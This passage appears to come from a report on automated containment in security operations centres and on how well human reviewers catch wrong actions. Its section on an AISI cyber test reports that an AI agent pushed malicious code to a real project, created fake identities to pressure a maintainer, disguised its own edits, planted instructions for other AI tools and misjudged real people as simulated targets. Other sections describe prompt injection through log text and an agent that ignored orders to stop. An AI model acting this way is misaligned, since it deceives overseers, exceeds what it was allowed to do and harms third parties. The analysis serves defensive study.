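| CrowdStrike update, July 2024 | Ordinary software distributing a faulty file | Unlikely | Days for some customers, often by hand |
| US National Security Agency outage, November 2026 | Apparently staff doing maintenance | Unlikely | About three days |
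| SANS Institute test of Microsoft Defender, 2026 | AI-based containment | Probably in part | Not reported |
| Kibana permission flaws, 2026 | A rule whose writer lacked the right permission | Yes, if only authorised staff could approve | A software update |
| AISI test, July 2026 | A language-model agent | Probably, for the worst actions | Runs stopped within an hour of the alert |

### Faulty updates to protective software

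Cloudflare's network delivers websites' pages and filters out attacks. Its Bot Management service uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a program, and customers can block visitors based on the score. The model relies on a file listing the traits it should consider. Cloudflare rebuilds this file every few minutes and sends it to its whole network so the model can keep up with attackers.

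On 18 November 2025, that process took down much of the network. In an account published the same day, Cloudflare (2025) traced the failure to a change its engineers had made to a database's permissions at 11:05 UTC. The change caused the query that builds the file to return duplicate entries. The file normally listed about 60 traits, and the software that reads it could accept no more than 200. When the file exceeded that limit, the software crashed and visitors saw error pages. (Cloudflare also says that the file doubled in size, which would not take 60 traits past 200.)

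Some customers were still on an older version of the software, which kept running but gave every request a score of zero. Customers who blocked suspected bots therefore turned away large numbers of real people. The result was much like a mass wrongful containment, although the fault, not the model, produced the zeros.

Human approval would not have been practical here. Nobody could approve each blocked visitor, and a person asked to approve a new file every five minutes would soon stop reading the files. An automatic check on the file's size would have been more useful. Cloudflare said afterwards that it would check its own files as strictly as it checks users' input.

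The fault was easy to undo once the engineers had identified it. An automated test detected a problem at 11:31, but they did not focus on restoring an earlier version of the file until 13:37. Most traffic was normal by 14:30, and everything worked by 17:06. Cloudflare was introducing the database change gradually, which is usually a sensible precaution, but this caused good and bad versions of the file to alternate. Each version went to the whole network at once, so the network kept recovering and failing again, and staff suspected an attack. Most customers also couldn't log in to Cloudflare's control panel, because its login page depended on another service that had failed. ThousandEyes (2025), which monitors internet services from outside, saw the errors begin at about 11:30 and also located the fault in Cloudflare's servers.

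A similar fault caused an earlier, larger outage on 19 July 2024, when CrowdStrike sent customers a faulty configuration file for its security software and Windows machines that loaded it crashed. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million devices were affected. The crashes resulted from a software fault, not a decision by an AI system. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many machines could no longer start normally, so staff had to repair them one at a time. Cloudflare recovered faster largely because its machines could still receive a new file.

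### Patching in haste

On 17 November 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) lost the use of NSANet, the internal network on which its staff exchange classified information. The agency said the trouble began during scheduled maintenance. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, blamed patches for PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and said some systems had not restarted as expected.

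The agency closed its campus to most employees that evening, according to sources quoted by Matishak (2026, *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network*). It staggered arrivals the next day because logging in put the most strain on the network. Matishak (2026, *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions*) reported that service was mostly normal on that Friday, after three days of disruption. His sources said intelligence work had continued throughout.

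AI played at most an indirect part in this outage. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that AI had helped to find the PHP flaws. Matishak wrote the day after the outage that it was still unknown whether AI or people had found the flaw involved. Neither report suggests that AI chose or installed the patch.

Somebody had presumably already approved the maintenance, so a second approval would have helped only if the second approver knew the systems might not restart. Testing a restart on a copy or patching a few machines first would have been a better safeguard.

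But delaying a patch also has risks. Grantham-Philips and colleagues cite a Google report that attackers now use language models to find a flaw by studying the patch that fixes it, so waiting can become more dangerous once a patch is published. In ABC News' *National intelligence director says no signs of cyberattack amid tech outage concerns* (2026), Senator Mark Warner describes pressure to patch flaws immediately and "often all at once". A faulty patch can then disable every system on the same day.

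Installing changes gradually doesn't catch every fault either. Microsoft traced its global outage of 11 November partly to a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing over the summer. It said AI was not involved but did not say what the fix was for, so the fix may not have been a security measure.

### Turning containment against its owner

Automatic containment gives an intruder another way to cause an outage. *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (Enriquez, 2026), a student paper for the SANS Institute, describes how false signs of an attack can lead defensive software to lock out the organisation it protects. Enriquez tested this on a network with 18 user accounts by imitating an intruder working through several of them. The signs were strong enough to trigger Microsoft Defender, which disabled all 18 accounts, including the domain administrator's, according to CSO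 Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026). Nobody could then access the network's directory.

In one sense, Defender made no mistake. The activity was designed to look like an attack, so each detection could count as correct under Microsoft's 99% standard. The harm came from disabling so many accounts together. The cost rule as stated earlier considers one action at a time, but the cost of disabling an administrator's account depends on how many other administrators can still sign in. If $C_k$ is the added cost of disabling the $k$-th account, software that is 99% confident should continue only while

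$$C_k < 99L$$

If $L$ is 50,000, as in the earlier example, the limit is 4.95 million. Disabling a clerk's account costs far less than that, but disabling the last administrator's account might cost more if the company cannot operate until somebody rebuilds its directory. Software that uses the same $C$ for every account would not distinguish between them.

The test shows that this failure is possible, but it used a network with only 18 accounts, so it is weak evidence of how far the failure would spread in a company with thousands. The method also requires an intruder who is already inside the network. CSO Online connects the result to automatic device isolation, which was new at the time, but the test involved disabling accounts, which Defender could already do.

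Microsoft declined to comment on the paper. It advised customers to keep automatic containment on, and pointed out that they can exclude accounts and reverse any action. Excluding one emergency administrator account would have kept the directory accessible in the test, though an intruder who obtained that account would also escape automatic containment. Reversing an action requires a security operator with the right role, and if those operators sign in through the same directory, the containment could lock them out of the controls that undo it.

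Requiring human approval only for actions on administrators' accounts might have been enough in the test, if the reviewer had recognised that the evidence was false. Recognising this would have been difficult, because the evidence was realistic enough to trigger Defender's response.

Enriquez also describes a real incident from the spring of 2025, in which Defender acted correctly but confused the organisation's analysts. An employee entered a password on a fraudulent website. Within minutes, Defender disabled the account, forced a password reset and restricted logins on several machines. The analysts did not realise that Defender had done this, so they mistook the restrictions for a spreading attack and called in senior security staff. Further investigation then revealed the cause. A clear notice that the analysts saw would have prevented the confusion, as would a request for approval.

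### Rules that bypass permission

An attacker can misuse automatic defences without misleading the detector if the software lets the wrong people control them. In Kibana, the interface to Elastic's log-analysis platform, staff can write detection rules and attach response actions that run whenever a rule raises an alert. Elastic requires separate permissions for writing rules and for taking response actions, because someone who is good at spotting suspicious logins shouldn't necessarily be able to isolate servers.

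Three flaws disclosed in 2026 broke that separation. The most serious, CVE-2026-72665, let users who could write and run detection rules trigger response actions they had no permission to take. According to Elastic's *Kibana 8.19.20, and 9.4.5 Security Update (ESA-2026-96)* (2026), this could expose information from the organisation's machines or allow unauthorised changes to them. The user needed a valid account, and the machines had to run Elastic's response software or a related query tool. Elastic fixed the flaw in versions 8.19.20 and 9.4.5 but offered no workaround for customers who could not upgrade. It had already repaired one of its own hosted services.

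Elastic's *Kibana 8.19.20, and 9.4.5 Security Update (ESA-2026-95)* (2026) covers a related flaw that let the same kind of user isolate machines. An earlier flaw, which Elastic fixed in March, had also let people who managed detection rules add machine isolation to those rules. In its notice on that flaw, *Security Update (ESA-2026-19)* (2026), the company advised customers to search their existing rules for unauthorised actions. The versions that fixed the March flaw were still vulnerable to both later flaws.

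Elastic's severity scores may understate the danger. Elastic rated CVE-2026-72665 at 8.1 out of 10 and the related flaw at 6.5, assuming that neither affects availability, meaning whether people can still use a system. But isolating a machine makes it unavailable to most of the people who rely on it. Rating that effect as high would raise the related flaw's score to 8.1. NVD's *CVE-2026-72665 Detail* (2026), the US government's entry, repeats Elastic's description and adds no independent test.

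These flaws did not involve a decision by AI. Requiring an authorised person to approve each action would have blocked them, unless the same flaw also bypassed the approval. Automated rules replace that approval with a decision made in advance, so anyone who can edit the rules can in effect order the response. Organisations that automate containment therefore need to protect the right to edit its rules as carefully as the right to isolate a machine.

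None of the three notices reports that anyone exploited a flaw. For CVE-2026-72665, Elastic also lists no specific signs of exploitation to check for, so customers might have trouble telling whether they were attacked.

### Manipulating the evidence an agent reads

Attackers can also mislead a language-model agent by planting text in the logs it reads. Xu and colleagues warned that an agent may mistake log text for instructions. A record of a failed login, for instance, may include whatever the visitor typed as a username. An agent that obeyed such text might disable an innocent person's account or close the alert about the real intruder.

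Human approval helps only with the first error, because when an alert is wrongly closed, the reviewer has no action to approve. The design that Kaspersky described, in which fixed code controls high-impact actions, doesn't catch wrongly closed alerts either. Checking a sample of closed alerts would catch some of these errors, but probably only after the intruder had used the extra time.

Removing instruction-like text from the logs would not solve the whole problem either, because false evidence alone was enough in Enriquez's test. An agent that investigates more thoroughly might notice inconsistencies in the evidence, but an attacker who controls several accounts can make false activity quite consistent.

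Attempts to plant instructions for AI systems have already happened outside the laboratory. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an agent that tried to leave malicious instructions where it expected other AI systems, including people's coding tools, to find and follow them. AISI found no resulting harm. The incident shows that the method is a realistic threat, but it doesn't show how often it would work against a SOC's agents.

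### An agent that exceeded its task

That agent was Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, and it did more than plant instructions. In July 2026, AISI was testing whether agents could retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It ran the exercise 122 times with seven models, having deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the models' safeguards against hacking.

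In the most serious case, the agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. It created fake identities and used them to pressure the maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code.

AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports a matching figure for Mythos 5, which took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs.

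The conditions partly explain this behaviour. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the exercise appear unsolvable within the agent's limits, and AISI had not specifically forbidden it to deceive people. But the agent also acted this way in some runs where it had the instructions needed to succeed legitimately.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar but less prominent results in models from other companies.

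This matters for human approval because a reviewer may rely on the agent's own explanation of an action. If the agent wrote that a target was simulated, a busy reviewer might accept a harmful step that would otherwise have looked alarming. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that such justifications could make monitoring harder.

Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this is because the models were trained better or because they recognised that they were being tested. If the second explanation is right, good behaviour in tests would be weak evidence of good behaviour on a live network.

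Mythos 5 was playing the attacker, so the incident is not a case of automatic defence going wrong. It is still relevant because an autonomous security agent may also have a difficult goal and many possible steps, and may have much more access than Mythos 5 had. For example, an agent told to stop an intrusion might try to disable the machine the attack was coming from, which could belong to another victim. AISI's test did not examine whether defensive agents do this.

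Human approval worked where the agent could not proceed without it. The maintainer had to accept the malicious code before it could enter the project, but the agent could message strangers without approval. AISI admits that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

Through general security monitoring, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, and within an hour it had stopped every run and isolated the machines. But the behaviour had begun on 25 July, and nobody was watching the exercise in real time. AISI later worked with the code-hosting site GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind and warn the people it had contacted. It has since tightened limits on internet access and is adding live monitoring. In its October follow-up, AISI (2026) argues that a test environment has to prevent harm even when the model misbehaves. The same principle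 would suit an agent with access to a company's servers.

### Why the cases don't give a rate

Anthropic searched its records for other incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The apparent rate of such incidents depends heavily on what the researchers count.

| Search | Found | Searched | Apparent rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's July test | 10 runs | 122 runs | 1 in 12 |
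| Anthropic's first scan | 3 incidents | About 141,000 transcripts | 1 in 47,000 |
| Anthropic's wider scan | 4 incidents | About 481 million transcripts | 1 in 120 million |

The highest of these rates is about ten million times the lowest. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the first scan covered tests in which the model might have had internet access, while the wider scan included much unrelated work. In most of that work, the model probably had no opportunity to reach anyone else's systems. The first scan also missed the fourth incident because it left out some relevant transcripts.

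The runs behind AISI's rate were also not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same exercise, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind, so a single early incident may have made later ones more likely. None of the three rates applies to agents that defend a network.

For automatic containment, the missing number is the share of mistakes that anyone publishes. Suppose that Defender makes about 680 mistaken disruptions a month, the earlier figure for a 1% error rate, and that one in 10,000 leads to a published account. If mistakes were independent, the chance of seeing no such account in a year would be

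$$e^{-12 \times 0.068} \approx 44\%$$

With an error rate of 0.1%, the chance of a year with no published cases would be about 92%. Such a year would be unsurprising at either rate, so customers can't treat a lack of published cases as proof that mistakes are rare.

Published cases are also a poor guide to which causes do the most harm. Cloudflare had to explain an outage that was visible worldwide, but a company that wrongly isolates one laptop can release it and tell nobody. Large failures that affect many organisations are therefore much more likely to become public than small wrongful containments, even if the small ones add up to more lost work.

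## Studies of human approval: do reviewers catch mistakes?

Requiring approval makes response safer only if reviewers reject wrong actions, accept right ones and decide in time. Two things make this harder: automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily, and alert fatigue, the loss of attention from handling too many alerts, most of them false. Researchers can plant mistakes in an experiment and count how many of them the reviewers catch, whereas published incidents can't show how often automatic responses are wrong.

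### Analysts given wrong verdicts

The most relevant experiment, from Microsoft, is reported in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025). Bono had 167 professional security analysts judge 25 emails each and paid them partly for speed and accuracy. One group of 56 saw the verdicts and explanations of Microsoft's agent, while a control group of 52 did not. The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono planted two wrong verdicts in each analyst's queue, one false alarm and one false all-clear.

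| Agent's verdict | Analysts who saw it and agreed | Analysts who reached the same answer unaided |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correctly | 88% | 82% |
| Malicious, wrongly | 54% | 48% |
| Harmless, correctly | 86% | 65% |
| Harmless, wrongly | 46% | 17% |

When the agent wrongly cleared a malicious email, seeing its verdict made analysts almost three times as likely to miss the threat, which is a strong automation bias. For false alarms, the difference between 54% and 48% could easily be chance. But each analyst saw only one false alarm, so the experiment could have missed a true increase of up to about 25 points.

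Analysts failed to catch more than half of the agent's false alarms. Bono concludes that they do not approve its malicious verdicts without checking them. That may be right, but a safeguard has to catch mistakes whatever causes them.

If analysts judged isolation requests the way they judged these emails, their approval would be more useful when the software was less accurate. In the earlier example of the 1,000-computer firm, investigation left ten true alarms and one false one. Requiring approval would then prevent an average of about 0.5 wrongful isolations and block 1.2 correct ones. Without the investigation, there would be 100 false alarms, and approval would prevent 46 wrongful isolations while still blocking 1.2 correct ones.

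Bono also recommends that analysts skip emails the agent considers harmless, because analysts tend to agree with it. This seems too strong. If the agent caught 80% of malicious emails, analysts who reviewed only the emails it flagged would confirm about 70% of all malicious emails. Reviewing every email would raise that to about 81%, but analysts would have to read roughly five times as many emails.

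### Approving out of habit

Repeated requests can make reviewers much less careful. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers supervised a coding agent. Partway through each session, one permission request contained a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

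The testers' decisions also suggest that a person adds little as a backup to the automated check. The testers caught six of the 116 commands it missed.

Anthropic has an interest in this result because it sells the product that contains the check. The testers worked in a test environment, where a mistake would not damage their own projects. Anthropic doesn't report how many safe commands the check blocked in the experiment, so the 89% can't be weighed against the rate of false alarms. The company still advises customers to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, a category that includes many response actions.

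Better approval requests can help reviewers catch mistakes. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studied actions that look harmless until a reviewer knows what came before. For example, an agent asks to send a file to an approved auditor, but the file contains invoice records that the user had said not to share. The researchers gave 80 unpaid volunteers 12 requests each, half of which were unsafe.

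| What reviewers saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests rejected | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. The further gain from organising it could be chance.

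Reviewers may not notice when they are doing badly. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people supervise a coding agent. They readily spotted faults that caused a visible failure, but often felt highly confident while missing faults that didn't. A wrongly closed alert may likewise produce no visible sign, whereas a wrongful containment usually comes to light when somebody complains.

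Another possible remedy is to make reviewers think before they approve. Sabri's *Stop Pressing 1*, a poster at the hacker conference DEF CON 34, describes a test in which operators must type what they expect the agent to do before they can approve a request. The test compares their prediction with what the agent does, and counts both the planted misbehaviour they catch and the clean requests they wrongly flag. The abstract gives no results, and a companion pilot uses high-school computer science classes, so neither yet shows whether the method would help analysts.

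### Evidence from medicine, aviation and the military

Studies from other fields suggest that expertise helps reviewers catch mistakes, but that experts still miss some. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence from settings such as aviation that people overlook problems an automated system fails to flag and follow its incorrect advice. It also describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. A security product that lets reviewers approve an action with one click but requires a written reason to reject it could have the same effect.

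In medicine, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) examined 560 AI-assisted assessments by pathology experts. Wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement in 38 cases (about 7%), and correct advice led them to fix an error in 29. The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those with good advice, so it can't be compared directly with Bono's 46%. In a military experiment, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that West Point cadets had about 60% lower odds than the general public of following incorrect AI advice. Their training may explain this, but cadets differ from the public in other ways.

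A review of studies on explainable AI, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), found weak or no automation bias when experts did tasks from their own work. Results from volunteers and paid testers may therefore exaggerate how often analysts would approve a bad action. This concern applies less to Bono's result, because the participants were professionals doing a familiar task.

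### What analysts know that the software doesn't

Even imperfect reviewers can contribute knowledge of the business that the software lacks. The best evidence comes from *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), a study at a university SOC. Banstola, Irving and colleagues built an assistant that investigated alerts and drafted reports but could not change anything, and compared its drafts with what six analysts filed on 108 tickets.

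The analysts used at least some of the draft's text on 91% of tickets, but kept its verdict on only 67%. They deleted its recommended action on 34 tickets and never added one. The assistant's verdict was uncertain on 40 alerts, and analysts closed 26 of those as benign. Fifteen of the 26 involved the same tunnelling service, which makes a private computer reachable from the internet. The analysts knew that students often ran such services on their own devices, but none of the assistant's tools provided that information.

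If the assistant had been able to act, this review might have prevented many needless disruptions. However, nobody independently checked whether the analysts were right, so some of the deleted actions may have been necessary. Some of the analysts' knowledge could also be built into the software, since one written exception would have covered all fifteen alerts. But an intruder could use the same service, and an analyst might notice a suspicious case that the exception would hide.

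Analysts used the assistant much more after the researchers added screenshots of its sources, which made its claims easier to verify. People may still skip the check, however. A SOC manager told Thurner and colleagues that staff skip a review because the model has been reliable, then keep skipping it until the model makes more of the decisions without anyone noticing. Most of their interviewees wanted models to err towards false alarms and leave verification to people. If people confirm half of those false alarms, the result could be a lot of wrongful containment.

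Other studies of assistants in SOCs measure how people use them or how quickly people work with them. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) summarises one in which 45 analysts sent 3,090 queries to GPT-4 over ten months, mostly to understand commands or write text. *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (2024) found that organisations resolved incidents 30% faster in the third month after adopting Microsoft's Security Copilot, with no significant change in the first two months. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators* (Bono and Xu, 2024) found that administrators were about 35% more accurate and 30% faster with it. These assistants can be useful, but the results don't show whether people catch their mistakes.

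### Reviewing 500 actions a day

Suppose software proposes 500 response actions a day and each takes two minutes to review. Reviewing them all would take almost 17 hours a day, which is more than two full-time analysts could do. Delays would be worse when many proposals arrived together. If an attack produced 60 at once, a lone analyst would need two hours to review them, while the average breakout time CrowdStrike reports is 29 minutes.

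Suppose also that 25 of the 500 actions are wrong, and that ten of those 25 are among the 50 actions that would be hardest to undo. For a quick review, the table uses Hossain and colleagues' results for the short description, and for a careful review that takes twice as long, it uses their results for organised evidence.

| What analysts review | Time | Mistakes caught (of 25) | Hard-to-undo mistakes let through (of 10) | Correct actions rejected |
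|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 500, quickly | 16.7 hours | 11 | 5.5 | 40 |
| All 500, carefully | 33.3 hours | 19 | 2.4 | 67 |
| A random 50, quickly | 1.7 hours | 1 | 9.6 | 4 |
| The 50 hardest to undo, carefully | 3.3 hours | 8 | 2.4 | 6 |

Carefully reviewing the riskiest tenth of actions stops more of the serious mistakes than quickly reviewing every action, takes a fifth of the time, and rejects far fewer correct actions. However, the other 15 mistakes go through unreviewed, which is acceptable only if they are easy to undo.

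Random sampling prevents almost no mistakes, but it can measure the software's error rate. After 20 days, reviewers would have a sample of 1,000 actions, enough to estimate a 5% error rate to within about 1.4 percentage points if they recognised the mistakes. Sorting by risk can't do this, because reviewers never see the actions that the software rates as safe.

The numbers would differ in practice because half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe, which gave participants reason to be suspicious. If only one action in twenty were a mistake, analysts would probably reject a smaller share of the correct actions and miss a larger share of the mistakes.

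### Alternatives to approving every action

Organisations can reserve human approval for actions that are hard to undo. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common version, in which fixed rules block dangerous actions, allow low-risk ones and send the rest to a person. The rules depend on classifying each action's reversibility and impact correctly. Categories that are too coarse cause safe actions to be blocked, and categories that are too fine are hard to maintain.

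In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated personal assistant, and tested three ways of dividing the work. The assistant took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for.

| Who decides | Requests per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
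| The person approves every action | 18.0 | 60% |
| A model allows some actions and refers the rest | 10.0 | 54% |
| The person sets standing rules in advance | 10.9 | 40% |

Screening by a model almost halved the number of approval requests, and protection fell only slightly. However, the model in this test referred all seven unrequested actions to the person, and a less accurate one would have let some through. Standing rules did worse, mainly because people avoided deciding in advance. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions those rules referred to them. A SOC that writes "ask an analyst" into most of its playbooks could have the same problem.

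Automatic expiry limits the harm from a mistake by ending containment after a set time unless somebody renews it. If software wrongly isolates a machine at 1 a.m. and staff arrive at 9 a.m., a two-hour limit cuts the interruption from eight hours to two. The same limit would also release a real intruder at 3 a.m. None of these experiments tests expiry, so the case for it rests on reasoning like this. It probably works best if the software has to re-examine the evidence before letting containment lapse.

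Letting an agent act while a supervisor can stop it avoids the approval queue, but the supervisor has to be fast. In Microsoft's QNET case, isolation was complete 26 seconds after Defender selected it, while Hossain's volunteers typically took 33 seconds to judge well-organised evidence. The agent may also ignore instructions. Yan cites a safety researcher whose agent began deleting real emails despite being told to confirm first, and didn't stop when told to. Staff therefore need a way to cut off an agent's access from outside, without relying on it to obey a message.

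Reviewing an action after the system takes it adds no delay and lets analysts see what the action did. Dissanayake's results suggest that people are better at finding faults after a visible failure, so this kind of review best suits reversible actions that users will notice, such as isolating a laptop.

No experiment compares all these arrangements in a working SOC. In ViB's survey, 57% of organisations using AI required a person to review every verdict. Many of them could therefore run such a comparison by planting known mistakes in their own queues.

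### Agents that check other agents

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found that using more agents as reviewers does not reliably make up for the limits of human attention. One test asked agents to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient, but it was impossible to meet both requirements.

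A single agent usually gave more weight to catching sepsis than a team of nine running on the same model. The share of cases caught by the team's software was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's with Claude Mythos Preview, and 36 points lower with Claude Opus 4.7. The researchers tried dedicated reviewers, agents reviewing one another and review by the team's manager, but none of these reliably closed the gap, even when the reviewers were told to focus on safety.

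The main cause in this test was diffusion of responsibility. Each agent focused on its own part, so the team was less likely to test the finished software or fix a problem it found. Statistically, these differences in behaviour accounted for 84% of the gap. The most reliable remedy was to write down the safety requirements and make one agent responsible for the whole system, with the ability to change any part of it.

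This explanation may also fit Anthropic's more successful automated check, which has a single task and the power to block a command. But Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models and no security tasks, and diffusion of responsibility explained less of the gap in their second software test. Their safety score for sepsis counted only missed cases, so software that treated every patient would have scored perfectly. A security agent designed only to avoid missing attacks might isolate far too many machines.

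Clear responsibility wouldn't solve every problem either. A checking agent that reads the same logs as the first would see the same false evidence that Enriquez used to make Defender disable 18 accounts. Consulting an independent source, for example by calling the person whose account is about to be disabled, might reveal more than reading the logs again.

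## Official guidance and law: who may let software act, and who answers for it

Governments have published plenty of advice on when security software should wait for human approval, but few binding rules. Organisations therefore decide how much authority to give the software, and contracts largely determine who pays when it is wrong.

### The Five Eyes guidance

The most cautious advice comes from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US. Six agencies from these countries jointly wrote the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026). It covers agents built on language models in any kind of work and sorts their risks into five categories. The last column gives an example of each category for an agent that can disable administrators' accounts.

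| Risk category | What the agencies mean | What could happen |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | The agent has more access than its task requires | An intruder who takes over the agent locks out every administrator |
| Design and configuration | The set-up is weak, for example because the system checks permissions only at start-up | The agent keeps its power to disable accounts after staff withdraw it |
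| Behaviour | The agent pursues its goal in an unintended way, or an attacker manipulates it | Told to stop an intrusion, the agent disables everyone who signed in that night |
| Structural | Faults spread between connected agents and tools | One agent wrongly labels an account as compromised, and the others accept the label |
| Accountability | Nobody can reconstruct how the system reached a decision | Staff can't tell which log entry led to the lockout |

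The agencies advise organisations to use such agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. The people who design or run the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval, and a person should approve high-impact actions beforehand. An agent should have only the access its task requires, with temporary credentials for more powerful actions. Organisations should also classify each action by its impact, likelihood and reversibility, and put reversibility ahead of efficiency.

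None of this guidance is binding. The agencies state that it is not legal advice and accept no liability for losses from relying on it. A court might still treat it as evidence of what a careful organisation would have done.

### Disabling an administrator's account

If the suspicious 3 a.m. sign-in had used an administrator's password instead of the accounts clerk's, the organisation would first have to classify the action of disabling that account under the Five Eyes guidance. Disabling it is easy to undo unless no other administrator can sign in, as in Enriquez's test of Microsoft Defender, so a fixed label in a policy document isn't enough.

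The action is clearly high-impact, so the agent would prepare it and wait for a person to approve it. The agent would have no standing power over administrators' accounts and would receive a temporary credential only after approval. For high-stakes actions, the agencies recommend agreement among several agents as well as human approval. Agreement among agents adds little protection if they all read the same false evidence.

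The guidance is weakest on what happens when nobody responds to an agent's request for approval. The agencies advise that an agent should stop and escalate to a person when it is uncertain, which they describe as failing safe. Stopping is usually safe for an agent that approves payments, but if an agent is facing an intruder who has an administrator's password, stopping leaves the intruder in control. The guidance does not set a time limit for a response or name a substitute for an unavailable approver.

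It also focuses on systems built on language models, so it mostly would not cover a conventional playbook that disabled the same account, even though the lockout would be identical.

The Australian Signals Directorate published more specific advice for defenders in the same month. *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026) recommends limiting autonomous actions to those that are "narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible". It allows software to run several playbooks at once at machine speed, provided that people oversee high-impact decisions. It also recommends human approval for "high impact or state-changing actions". Ending a session changes a system's state, so the advice, read literally, calls for approval even for that. The two recommendations are consistent only if approval can be given in advance.

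### What CISA and the FBI ask for

American agencies have recently put more emphasis on speed. On 30 November 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued an alert, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks*, about attackers who use AI agents to automate their intrusions. It reports "numerous incidents" at federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations. This is newer evidence of AI-driven attacks than Martin had in September, but CISA gives no count, so the alert isn't enough to determine how much the base rate of attacks has risen.

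*CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) makes a CISA alert sound somewhat more urgent than its wording suggests. The alert advises organisations to designate authorised users to perform "preapproved and tested containment actions" during an incident. People still carry out the containment, but they don't have to ask for permission first. The alert doesn't recommend that software act alone. It is advisory, although it points to a binding directive that tells federal civilian agencies how to prioritise security updates.

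The FBI goes further in *Countershift 01*, the first guide of its Countershift programme. The guide advises organisations to identify containment actions that can run automatically when predefined conditions are met, such as revoking compromised credentials and isolating systems. People remain responsible for choosing these actions, but they choose them in advance. The FBI's director promoted the programme the day after CISA's alert, according to *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026).

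This is explicit official support for response without human approval, with conditions. Organisations should start with narrow, reversible protections, test them, and set a review time for each. The test must show that the protection takes effect and notifies someone, and that the person named to undo it can then do so. Decisions on any action that could interrupt an essential service stay with the person who has authority over that service, and the organisation names a substitute in case that person can't be reached. The Five Eyes guidance does not include that last provision.

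The FBI's case for speed adds little independent evidence. The average breakout time it cites, 29 minutes, comes from "one firm's reporting" and matches CrowdStrike's figure. The FBI took its other figure, 72 minutes for data theft in the fastest quarter of intrusions, from another firm.

### Cyber Shield and its critics

The UK's Cyber Shield plan of July 2026 is more ambitious. The NCSC wants "red" agents to look for weaknesses and "blue" agents to defend against them, within limits set by the systems' owners, government bodies or regulators. According to Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield*, the agents would share what they learn across organisations and use it to detect and contain threats. The plan also includes automated nationwide action, such as blocking known malicious domains.

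Conventus Law's *UK National Cyber Security Centre calls for input* describes the NCSC's plan to find weaknesses and threats first and automate repair later. Most of this does not exist yet. The Record reports that some automated scanning of British networks already exists, but fully autonomous repair does not, and that the NCSC set no timetable.

The critics Computer Weekly quotes mostly doubt that organisations are ready. Michael Adjej of Illumio points to old equipment, slow patching and cost. Kevin Marriott of Immersive asks whether anyone will act on the weaknesses the agents find. Michael Jepson of CybaVerse argues that many break-ins result from weak passwords and poor configuration rather than the sophisticated attacks Cyber Shield is meant to stop. All three work for security companies, but they are not simply promoting automation. Chismon, who works at the NCSC, made similar points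 about old servers and firewall changes.

The article includes no direct reply to them, but Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, had already acknowledged "significant delivery challenges" and said that government could not build or run the system alone. His comments answer the complaint about overconfidence, but not the question of who will pay to replace old equipment.

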